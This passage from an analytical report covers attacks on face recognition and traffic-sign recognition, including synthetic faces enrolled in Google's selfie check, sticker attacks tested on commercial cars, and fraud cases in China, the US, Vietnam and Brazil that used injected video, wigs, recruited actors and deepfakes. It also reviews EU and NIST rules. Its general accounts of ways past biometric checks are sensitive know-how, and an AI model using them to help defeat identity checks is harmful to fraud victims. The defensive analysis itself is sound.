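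Apple may change the software before the public release, which journalists expected in mid-December. The Dutch finding that face unlock was safe on every tested Apple phone dates from July, before this feature existed, so it doesn't cover the iPhone Duo.

### Synthetic faces in Google's selfie check

In late July 2026, Google began letting users log in to an account or recover access to it with a selfie video. Google said the feature includes active liveness detection and protection against deepfakes. In August, the security company Reality Defender tried to enrol synthetic faces in it. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* reports that an employee made two attempts, using an account the company owned, and that both succeeded.

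The tester used commercially available face-swapping software and did not break into Google's computers or build a special deepfake model. This suggests that an attacker would not need rare skills to enrol a synthetic face. The tester also manipulated the camera feed, so the test covered injection of the video as well as its content.

An attack that works only half the time would succeed on both tries in a quarter of such tests. Reality Defender also noted that an attack that worked with its equipment might not work with a different set-up.

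In this test, the employee passed the check at enrolment but did not try to impersonate another user whose face Google already held, so nobody took over an account. A thief would also have to get past any other checks Google uses, such as those for suspicious logins.

The practical harm from the demonstrated weakness is uncertain. A thief who already controls an account might enrol a face to get back in later, but he could use his own face for that. A synthetic face would mainly help him hide who he is.

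Reality Defender concluded that services need deepfake detection, which it sells. It had a commercial reason to run the test, and more reason to publish a success than a failure. The two enrolments may still be genuine, but this commercial interest is a good reason for an independent tester to repeat them with many more attempts and several kinds of equipment.

### Published road-sign attacks on commercial cars

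The experiments with altered stop signs described earlier tested researchers' own models. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested several attacks on four commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and presented the results at a security conference in 2025. Only two previous published studies of printed attacks on road signs, from 2022 and 2024, had tried a commercial car. Each used a single model of car, which the 2022 study did not identify.

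#### The cars and the attacks

The four cars were models from 2023 or 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each had a camera behind the windscreen and showed recognised signs to the driver. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five functions to test.

Wang and colleagues studied hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it. They chose the three published attacks that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests:

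- a 2018 attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who had adapted their earlier stickers to object detectors
- a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues
- a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues, which had reportedly worked on one unidentified commercial car.

The original researchers had not released their software, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from them. In white-box tests, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals and the third worked considerably better. The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be the result of poor rebuilding.

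The parameters of the cars' software were secret, so the team prepared each attack on two surrogate models and relied on it transferring to the cars. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions gave 30 combinations. The team put the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, and repeated each combination three times.

An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. That was before the car passed a stop sign, or as it passed a speed limit sign, because the cars that recognised speed limits showed a new limit only from that point.

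#### What happened on the roof

All four cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car.

| Car | Function | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop signs | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop signs | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | Speed limits | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | Speed limits | 0 of 6 |
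| 4 | Speed limits | 0 of 6 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original studies had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models.

The earlier rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had the highest reported transfer rate (89.8%), failed in all ten of its combinations. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had the lowest rate (18.9%), but with one of the two surrogates it hid the stop sign from the second car every time. For that one function, a commercial product was more vulnerable than the research models. Wang and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that new research takes a long time to reach cars.

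Three runs per combination are few, as the arithmetic at the start of this section shows. But the car had many chances to read the sign as it approached on each run, and the outcome never varied between runs, so the two successes were probably not luck. More runs would also have made changing light a problem. Testing one car already took over two hours, and the researchers estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

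The researchers say their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and treated all of a brand's models as having the same system.

#### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been.

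Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute. Object tracking typically holds an object for no more than about three seconds, but these cars held the sign in memory until they had passed its position. This design suits the driver's needs, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view of it.

Hiding a sign is much harder if the car remembers signs it has read. The attack has to work for the car's whole approach, because one correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign. But memory also makes a false sign easier to plant, since the car may store it after one wrong reading.

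Suppose an attack succeeds in 50% of frames, and the car takes ten independent frames as it approaches. The chance of hiding a real sign in all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The chance of making a false sign appear in at least one frame is 1 minus that number, or about 99.9%. Averaging the results over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

| Independent chances to read the sign | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign appears at least once |
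|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Successive frames show almost the same picture, so they are not independent. If an attack worked either in every frame of an approach or in none, both rates would stay at 50% however many frames there were. Real attacks fall between this case and full independence. A single frame may also be too short for a car to store a sign, since the shortest display in the memory test lasted one second.

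#### Measuring the whole approach

To account for memory, Wang and colleagues divided the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the car can recognise an ordinary sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store what it sees, the number of stretches is

m = d / (v × t)

If a hiding attack succeeds at rate fⱼ in stretch j, and an attack that creates a false sign succeeds at rate gⱼ, the chances of success over the whole approach are

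hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

false sign = 1 − (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₘ)

Most earlier studies measured success in fixed bands of distance, such as 0 to 5 metres. If m stretches are divided equally among n bands, each band contains m/n stretches, so the researchers raise each band's success rate to the power m/n and multiply the results. They also proved that if both attacks have the same success rate in each band, hiding a sign can never be more successful overall than creating a false one.

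The next table applies the measure to the three hiding attacks, which the researchers printed and photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The results are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. They come from models, and nobody tested the cars this way.

| Attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Six other models, average per frame | Six other models, whole approach |
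|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack is misleading because the rate varied widely with distance. In the white-box test, the attack hid the sign in 88.9% of frames taken within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of those taken from 15 to 20 metres away. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one before reaching the last few metres.

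Two of the attacks worked better over the whole approach to the sign against the six unfamiliar models than against the model they were made for. The results for unfamiliar models are averages, so this could happen if a few of the six missed the sign at every distance while the others usually recognized it. The second car's stop-sign function may have a similar weakness.

The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Zhao and colleagues designed one attack to hide a sign and another to create a false one. In the white-box test, the hiding attack was about three times as successful per frame, but over the whole approach the false sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Against unfamiliar models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%.

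The size of an improvement can also depend on how success is counted. One technique for making false signs work at more distances raised the average success rate per frame from below 70% to above 80%. Counted per approach to the sign, success rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked at some point on nearly every approach.

#### How much memory explains

Memory probably contributed to the attacks' failures on the roof, but it cannot explain all of them. No attack worked on the first car, even though it did not keep signs in memory, and the only car that an attack defeated was the second, which did. Some of the cars' detectors may have resisted these particular stickers.

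Wang and colleagues point out that the six unfamiliar models' average over the whole approach, 12.6%, is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars than the per-frame average of 39.1% is. This fits their explanation but does not confirm it, because their formula assumes memory, which lowers the success rate it gives for hiding attacks.

The low speed of the test may also have favoured the cars. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If it needs half a second to store a sign, it has about 4.5 chances. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in each half-second would then hide the sign on 62% of approaches. At the 5 mph of the rooftop test, the car has about 27 chances, and the same attack would hide the sign on only 6%. This calculation exaggerates the difference because it treats the chances as independent, and pictures taken a metre apart are far from independent. Even so, attacks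 may succeed more often at normal speed than they did in the rooftop test.

Map data is a less likely explanation. A car that uses a map as well as a camera could register a sign that the camera misses, but no map contained the temporary signs on the roof.

#### What the cars did not face

The researchers did not try to make the four cars detect false signs. The high success rates for such attacks come from tests on models, so they indicate what to test next but do not show that cars on sale accept false signs. Because a car's memory of signs could help the attacker here, a test that covers only hidden signs could miss the more serious weakness.

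They also left out attacks that change one sign into another, such as the stop sign that a classifier read as a speed limit. How memory affects these attacks depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps the first reading, but a speed-limit attack has to work from close by if later readings replace earlier ones.

In a car that remembers the signs it reads, a defence against attacks that hide real signs needs to restore only one correct reading as the car approaches. A defence against false signs has to work every time, because the car may store a false sign after a single failure.

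The test measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. When a car only shows signs to its driver, an attentive driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The danger is greater when the driver relies on the display or the car acts on the signs it recognises.

Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars. By agreement with the companies, they published a list of five models without revealing which four they had tested or which one had failed. Owners of the vulnerable model therefore can't learn from the study that their car has the weakness or check whether a later software update has removed it.

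## Fraud cases and surveys: what attackers are reported to do

Criminals have got past face checks with prepared videos, photographs, forged documents and people recruited to show their own faces. None of the fraud reports below mentions a computed adversarial pattern. But police and journalists learn about only some frauds and often describe the technique vaguely, so these cases show which attacks have worked but not how common each one is.

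### Animated photographs on a Chinese tax platform

A group in Shanghai fooled a government-run identity check so that its shell company could issue false tax invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. The group used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent these videos to the platform instead of images from the phone's camera.

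This was an injection attack. The movements suggest that the platform used active PAD and that a prepared video could satisfy it.

Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district uncovered the face fraud while pursuing a very large invoice case, according to 袁 (2021), who reported on their press conference. The people involved had also helped others get past face checks in apps for payments, security and government services. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, reports that two people received jail sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan.

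The figure often quoted, more than 500 million yuan (about 76 million dollars), is the total value written on the invoices, not the loss. If buyers had used the invoices to avoid tax worth 5% of that amount, for example, the state would have lost 25 million yuan. The reports do not give the loss, the number of faces used or the number of failed attempts. The two defendants had been operating since 2018, so the method may have worked for a long time before anyone noticed.

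### A wig and forged licences in California

During the pandemic, California used the company ID.me to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits. Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed false claims with stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022) reports that, according to prosecutors, he wore a large, curly wig to verify fake driving licences from several states.

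The known size of the fraud grew as the case went on, and the early loss figure was about a quarter of the later one. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports at least 78 claims, about 68 of which the state had granted, and a loss of roughly 900,000 dollars. When a court sentenced Jaklitsch to six years and nine months in prison for this and a separate loan fraud, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, reported at least 180 false claims and at least 3.4 million dollars in actual losses in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*.

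ID.me identified Jaklitsch through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement. This is the only case described here in which the identity-check provider is reported to have found the fraud.

It is less clear that he fooled the face recognition software. The sentencing announcement says only that he gave ID.me false information, and does not mention wigs or selfies. If the forged licences carried his own photograph, the software correctly matched the selfie to the licence. In that case the document check failed, and neither a better face matcher nor better PAD would have stopped him. Searching for his face among all earlier claimants (1:N) might have, because the same face would have appeared under many names. He may have worn the wig to avoid being found this way, though the reports do not establish this.

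### Videos of willing account holders in Vietnam

Vietnamese police describe a fraud in which the attackers paid the people whose faces they used. VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* reports that an illegal gambling site hired people to open bank accounts, which a man in Taiwan then operated from computers. Transfers of 10 million dong (392 dollars) or more required a face check. The group passed this check with AI-generated videos of the account holders, so the holders did not have to be present for each transfer.

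Police found the videos while investigating the gambling site. They brought proceedings against 21 people and froze more than 500 accounts. They estimate that the group laundered over 1 trillion dong, about $39 million, between September 2024 and April 2025. That total counts money moved through the accounts, not money stolen from customers, and some of it may have moved in transfers too small to need a face check. The report doesn't describe how the videos reached the banks' software.

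The account holders had no reason to complain, unlike customers whose savings are stolen, so a bank that relies on complaints to learn when its face check fails would have missed this fraud.

Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* describes a very similar case, also involving illegal gambling and about 1 trillion dong. But it mentions 14 people instead of 21, and police in Ninh Binh province instead of Thai Binh. The two reports may describe separate cases or two stages of one, so anyone adding up losses from news reports could count the same money twice.

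*AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026), an entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, reports a third Vietnamese case. A group used face-spoofing software and manipulated phone cameras to get into more than 1,000 accounts, which it also traded. The entry's summary is AI-generated and gives no amount of money. The word "steal" is also ambiguous, since a traded account may have belonged to a victim or to somebody who sold it.

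### Several ways past a face check in Brazil

Brazilian reports cover a wider range of methods. The largest case concerns Gov.br, the account that Brazilians use for many public services. In May 2025, the Federal Police carried out an operation against a group that had broken into these accounts by imitating other people's faces. Brownpipe, a website that summarised the police statement, lists five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants but does not give the amount lost or the exact technique.

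Souza Júnior (2025), a cybersecurity consultant, writes in his newspaper column *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* that the group reached about 3,000 accounts with deepfakes, simulated videos and very realistic masks. He says it claimed leftover money belonging to dead people and took out loans in the names of living ones. He gives no source for these details. If they are right, the group used both presentation and injection attacks, but he doesn't say which kind opened most of the accounts.

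In two cases from 2026, criminals did not use software to imitate the victim's face. In the first, they took forged documents to bank branches, posed as customers who had lost their phones, and had the bank record a new face and fingerprint for the account. Estado de Minas' *Casal é preso por roubar biometria de vítima de Contagem* (2026) reports at least six victims in several states. The investigation began when one victim found he had lost control of his account, with an estimated loss of more than 100,000 reais.

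After the new enrolment, the face check accepted the criminals and locked out the customer. PAD at login could not have detected this attack on the enrolled photograph, because the person in front of the camera was real and matched the stored face. A bank could compare the new face with the old one before replacing it, but that might not have been enough here, since one of the suspects looked like the victim. Cameras at branches and cash machines recorded the criminals' real faces, and police used facial recognition to help identify them.

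In the second case, criminals recruited vulnerable people, whom they called "actors", to pass the face checks needed to open accounts in other people's names. Correio Braziliense's *Grupo montava 'escritórios do crime' para fraudar servidores públicos do DF* (2026) reports that the group also forged identity documents and chose victims with good credit scores. Police had confirmed two losses, of about 244,000 reais at one bank and 120,000 at another. As with the wig, if the forged documents showed the actors' own faces, the selfies would have genuinely matched the document photos.

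Some reported methods are cruder. Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy* describes a suspect who allegedly fixed large cut-out photographs of victims to a dummy, used it to pass a face check and open their mobile banking accounts, and applied for loans. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) describes a more technical method, in which a group used deepfake faces to get past a telephone company's checks. The group then took over victims' phone lines and used them to reach financial accounts, so a weak face check at one company can cause losses at another.

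The sums reported in these cases measure different things:

| Case | Reported sum | What it measures | How the fraud came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax platform | More than 500 million yuan | Value of the false invoices | Investigation of the invoices |
| California benefits | At least 3.4 million dollars | Actual loss to the state and federal governments | ID.me's internal investigation |
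| Vietnamese gambling site | More than 1 trillion dong | Police estimate of money laundered | Investigation of the gambling site |
| Brazilian re-enrolment | More than 100,000 reais | Estimated loss from one man's account | The victim noticed |
| Brazilian "actors" | About 364,000 reais | Two confirmed losses to banks | Not reported |

Better detection of prints, masks and injected video would have helped against some of these frauds, including the Chinese one. It would have done little against the re-enrolment or the actors, who showed the camera a live face. An operator that spends its whole security budget on PAD and IAD remains vulnerable to those methods.

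### Passing a facial age check

A facial age check estimates how old a person looks without comparing the face with anyone's photograph. A child trying to pass can therefore use any adult's face, which makes the attack easier than impersonating a specific person.

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services with pornography and some other harmful material to check users' ages. Within days, PC Gamer reported that people could pass the facial age check on the chat service Discord by showing the camera a realistic video game character on a screen, and that its own journalists had done so. This was a simple presentation attack. The journalists' success does not show how many children used it.

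Many users avoided the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The VPN provider Proton reported a rise of more than 1,400% in British sign-ups. It did not say how many were by children, and adults who disliked showing their face or passport also had reason to sign up. The regulator, Ofcom, responded by warning that services must not host or permit content that encourages children to use VPNs to get around the checks. The warning addresses the spread of instructions but does not make the face check harder to fool.

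A child can also ask an older friend or relative to take the check. The face is then live and adult, so neither PAD nor a more accurate age estimate would prevent this.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that criminals mostly defeat machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority. In one of their case studies, scammers got fake login pages designed to steal passwords past an image-based detector with simple changes, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

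The fraud cases above fit this argument well. A criminal who can buy a photograph or hire an actor has little reason to learn how a face recognition model works. Forged papers also work whichever model the bank uses, while a pattern computed to fool one model may fail when the bank changes its supplier.

Incident collections contain similar evidence. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists both the Chinese tax fraud and the fraud against ID.me as real incidents. It also describes a computed physical pattern that fooled a commercial face identification service, but MITRE's own security testers carried out that attack as an exercise. The OECD entries on Brazil and Vietnam describe deepfakes, manipulated cameras and lookalikes, not computed patterns.

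The absence of such patterns from these reports is only moderate evidence that criminals don't use them. If a fifth of all face-check frauds involved a computed pattern, a random sample of nine cases would still include no such fraud about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). These cases are also not a random sample. Most surfaced through money, documents or complaints, and investigators may never have examined the images closely enough to tell an adversarial example from an ordinary fake. The phrase "facial manipulation techniques", from the Gov.br case, could describe either. Attacks on road signs could also go unnoticed, because a driver whose car misses a sign may blame the car.

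Another reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that attackers don't need to understand a method to use a packaged version of it. The Shanghai group used an app to animate photographs, without having to build the model behind it. If somebody sold an equally convenient program for making adversarial examples, criminals' past behaviour would be a poor guide to what they would do next. The program would still have to work against an unknown model. It would also have to produce images that still work when captured by a camera, or include a way to bypass the camera and inject the image directly.

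Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems. An organisation without such tools is unlikely to notice an attack, so its belief that it has never been attacked is weak evidence that it hasn't been.

Newer evidence supports part of Apruzzese and colleagues' criticism. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Every kind was possible in at least some real systems. But researchers often assumed that attackers had information about the model or data that they would rarely have in practice. The survey covered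 AI systems in general, so it can't show how exposed face recognition is. It also didn't measure whether anyone had tried these attacks.

### Why fraud statistics are hard to use

A count of detected attacks depends on how many attacks there were, how many checks the supplier ran and how good its detector was. Suppose a supplier blocks 100 deepfakes in one year and 300 in the next, and announces a rise of 200%. Two quite different histories could produce the same announcement:

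| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **More customers** | | |
| Identity checks | 1 million | 3 million |
| Deepfakes blocked | 100 | 300 |
| Blocked per 10,000 checks | 1 | 1 |
| **A better detector** | | |
| Deepfakes attempted | 500 | 500 |
| Deepfakes blocked | 100 | 300 |
| Deepfakes missed | 400 | 200 |

In the first history, the share of checks with a blocked deepfake did not change. In the second, the number of successful attacks halved while the published figure tripled. A supplier can rarely report how many attacks it missed, because its system recorded them as genuine users. It can at least publish the number of checks and say whether its detector changed.

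OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026) says that criminals use face comparison tools to find people who resemble them and then try to pass as those people. The method is plausible, since a larger pool of photographs contains closer lookalikes. The claim comes from Serasa Experian, which sells fraud prevention. The entry describes the attempts as "numerous" but gives no percentage and no count of how many succeeded.

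Police figures have a different problem, because police sort records by crime and not by the system attacked. Correio Braziliense's *Deepfake* (2026) reports that police in Brazil's Federal District recorded 139 cases involving deepfakes between January and July 2026. The listed offences include 59 completed and 23 attempted frauds, as well as pornography, threats and stalking. The offences total 218, so some cases must appear under more than one heading. The article also describes a police operation against people who had faked celebrities' recommendations for a food supplement. That deepfake deceived customers and never had to pass a face check. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the figure of 139 about how often deepfakes defeat facial recognition.

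The criminal charge can also obscure the fact that a fraud involved a face check. The people in the Shanghai case were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. Since 2019, the Hongkou prosecutors had received 50 cases under that charge, involving 104 people, and few readers would guess that this total includes attacks on face recognition. Vietnam's central bank has a much larger count, a database of more than 350,000 accounts suspected of fraud, according to SGGP's *Banks, regulators tighten security as high-tech fraud escalates*. The database covers suspicious accounts of every kind, and being listed in it does not prove that an account was used for fraud.

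Banks know more about these attacks than they publish. Index.vn, summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that Binance, BBVA and Revolut knew that criminals were getting past their checks and called it an industry-wide problem. A bank that published its numbers might attract more attackers and lose customers to competitors that stayed silent. Victims may keep quiet because they are embarrassed or because the bank has already refunded them.

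The available reports would be easier to compare if they used the same terms. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a classification of selfie fraud for this purpose in September 2026. If police and suppliers used such categories, they could record the Shanghai videos, the Brazilian actors and the supplement advertisements separately, instead of calling two of them deepfakes and leaving out the third.

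## Rules for biometric systems

No rule for face recognition covers all the attacks described so far. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples and poisoning but sets no error rate for them, and its main technical duties don't apply to most of the identity checks that criminals have got past. US government guidelines limit how often printed photos and masks may succeed, but they are written for federal services and set no pass mark for injected video. European trust services, a private certification scheme, China and the UK have their own rules.

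### Which biometric systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act places its main technical duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry on biometrics, which has three parts:

- remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance
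- sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin
- recognising emotions.

The entry excludes verification if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Recital 54, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bases the high-risk category on the danger that errors in remote identification will lead to biased and discriminatory results. Legislators were therefore concerned more with how a system could harm the people it scans than with how attractive it is to criminals.

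The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples of where the line falls:

| Use | High-risk biometric system? |
|---|---|
| Searching for offenders in stadium camera footage after an incident | Yes |
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private security camera | Yes |
| Comparing visitors at a stadium entrance with a list of banned people | No |
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account | No |
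| Controlling entry to a port or an electricity facility | No |
| Estimating a person's age from their face | No |

In the two stadium examples, a ceiling camera can identify people who took no part in the check, whereas visitors at the entrance have to step in front of the system to get in. A banned fan who disguises himself to get past the entrance is attacking a system outside the high-risk category, but the footage search that might identify him after a fight inside is in the category. Age estimation is also outside this category because age is not a sensitive characteristic under EU data protection law.

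A system that falls outside this entry may still be high-risk under another one, such as the entry on migration and border control. These examples are only the Commission's interpretation, and its detailed guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

All the face-check frauds in the previous section involved verification or enrolment. On the Commission's reading, Article 15 would not have applied to those checks if they had taken place in the EU, but laws on data protection, payments or trust services might have.

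A provider whose system is on the list can still argue that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

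Under the draft, a system does more than prepare a decision if it produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case. A police search system that returns a ranked list of suspects seems to meet that test, though its supplier might argue that it only prepares a decision because a detective makes the final choice from the list.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers accidents under robustness (errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings) and attacks under cybersecurity (attempts by outsiders to change how the system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs).

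Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both. A supplier could truthfully report good robustness after testing only dark or blurred pictures and no deliberate attacks, so a buyer needs to ask which kind the supplier measured.

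The cybersecurity paragraph lists weaknesses specific to AI:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. The Article sets no test and no maximum success rate for attacks. An authority that wanted to reject the weakest model in the face-paint experiment, which was 48.7% accurate against one pattern, would have no legal threshold to cite and would have to argue that this accuracy was not appropriate.

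The list doesn't mention masks, printed photographs or injected video. The description of adversarial examples could cover a mask, since a mask is an input designed to make the model err, and the general duty to resist outsiders probably covers it. But a provider could also read "adversarial examples" as researchers usually do and test only small changes to image files, without testing attacks presented to the camera.

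Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires them to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. This information helps the buyer only if the provider chose a demanding test.

The Article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the current wording and wrote their analysis partly to help the people drafting those methods and the accompanying standards.

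### When the duties begin and who checks them

Providers of biometric systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

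Legislators cited late standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282, which could define the attack tests that Article 15 lacks. The Omnibus sets no date for its completion and provides only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

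The standard also affects who checks a system. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards can assess its own biometric system. If the standards don't exist, or the provider applies only part of them, it generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The Omnibus created separate approval codes for bodies that assess remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.

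A delay in the standard therefore makes independent assessment more likely, but leaves assessors without an agreed test of resistance to attacks. Once the standard exists, providers can avoid independent assessment by following it, so it matters a great deal whether the standard requires independent testing.

#### Systems already on sale

Many systems will not have to comply in December 2027. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that first sells a watchlist camera in November 2027 could sell the same camera to shopping centres for years. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

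This exemption could discourage improvements. If adding a defence against disguises counts as a significant change, a company that adds one might have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems, while a competitor that keeps its old design would stay exempt. Whether this happens depends on how authorities interpret "significant".

#### A second way to show cybersecurity

The Omnibus also copied a rule into the AI Act from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. But a product can handle ordinary security matters well, such as updates and access to data, and still have a model that is easy to fool, so a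 buyer should check that the declaration also covers adversarial examples and poisoning.

### The US limits for remote identity checks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give numbers where the AI Act gives general duties. The volume on identity proofing, SP 800-63A-4, covers how a service should establish who a new user is. In the abstract of an earlier draft, NIST said the requirements were for federal agencies and were not meant to constrain standards elsewhere. An agency can do the checks itself or hire a company, which must meet the same requirements. A private bank may choose to follow them but does not have to.

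The guidelines use "shall" for strict requirements and "should" for recommendations. The main limits are all strict:

| What the tester measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate (1:1) | 1 in 10,000 or better |
| False non-match rate (1:1) | 1 in 100 or better |
| False positives in database searches (1:N) | 1 in 1,000 searches or better |
| Impersonation attacks accepted by the whole system (IAPAR), for remote checks | below 7% |
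| Forged documents accepted by automated checks | 10% or less |
| Genuine documents rejected by automated checks | 10% or less |

Independent organisations must periodically test both the face matching and the attack detection. The provider must also assess its biometric technology in conditions like those of the actual service, with the kinds of device its users have. It must publish at least a summary of the biometric results. These requirements address several problems in the earlier evidence, such as certificates based on two phones and suppliers that published only their best results.

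#### What the 7% limit leaves open

The limit for impersonation attacks fell from 15% in a 2024 draft, as quoted by the supplier FaceTec, to 7% in the final guidelines. The guidelines require tests that conform to the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, but do not list the kinds of mask, print or screen that a laboratory must use. Results in NIST's own comparison of presentation attack detection (PAD) algorithms varied greatly by attack type, so two systems could both meet the limit after tests of very different difficulty.

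The guidelines also set no minimum number of attacks. Even if every attack fails, a laboratory needs at least 42 independent attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 7%, because 0.93⁴² is just under 5%.

The 7% limit applies to a single attempt. An attacker with exactly a 7% chance of success per attempt would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five independent tries, so the service also needs a limit on the number of attempts. The biometric requirements in this volume do not set one.

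The rules also do not limit how often presentation attack detection (PAD) flags genuine users (the BPCER). The limit on false non-matches covers comparisons between two faces, so a customer whom PAD stops before the comparison may not count toward it. A system could meet every biometric limit in the table and still turn away 15% of genuine users at the PAD stage.

Under a separate rule, no group may have an error rate more than 25% above that of the whole population. If the overall FNMR is 0.6%, for instance, no group's may exceed 0.75%. The provider must consider sex, age and skin tone where they affect performance. The rule's examples mention only matching errors. If it also applied to PAD, the gap between older and younger users in the Homeland Security demonstration would probably exceed the limit.

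#### Forged documents and repeated faces

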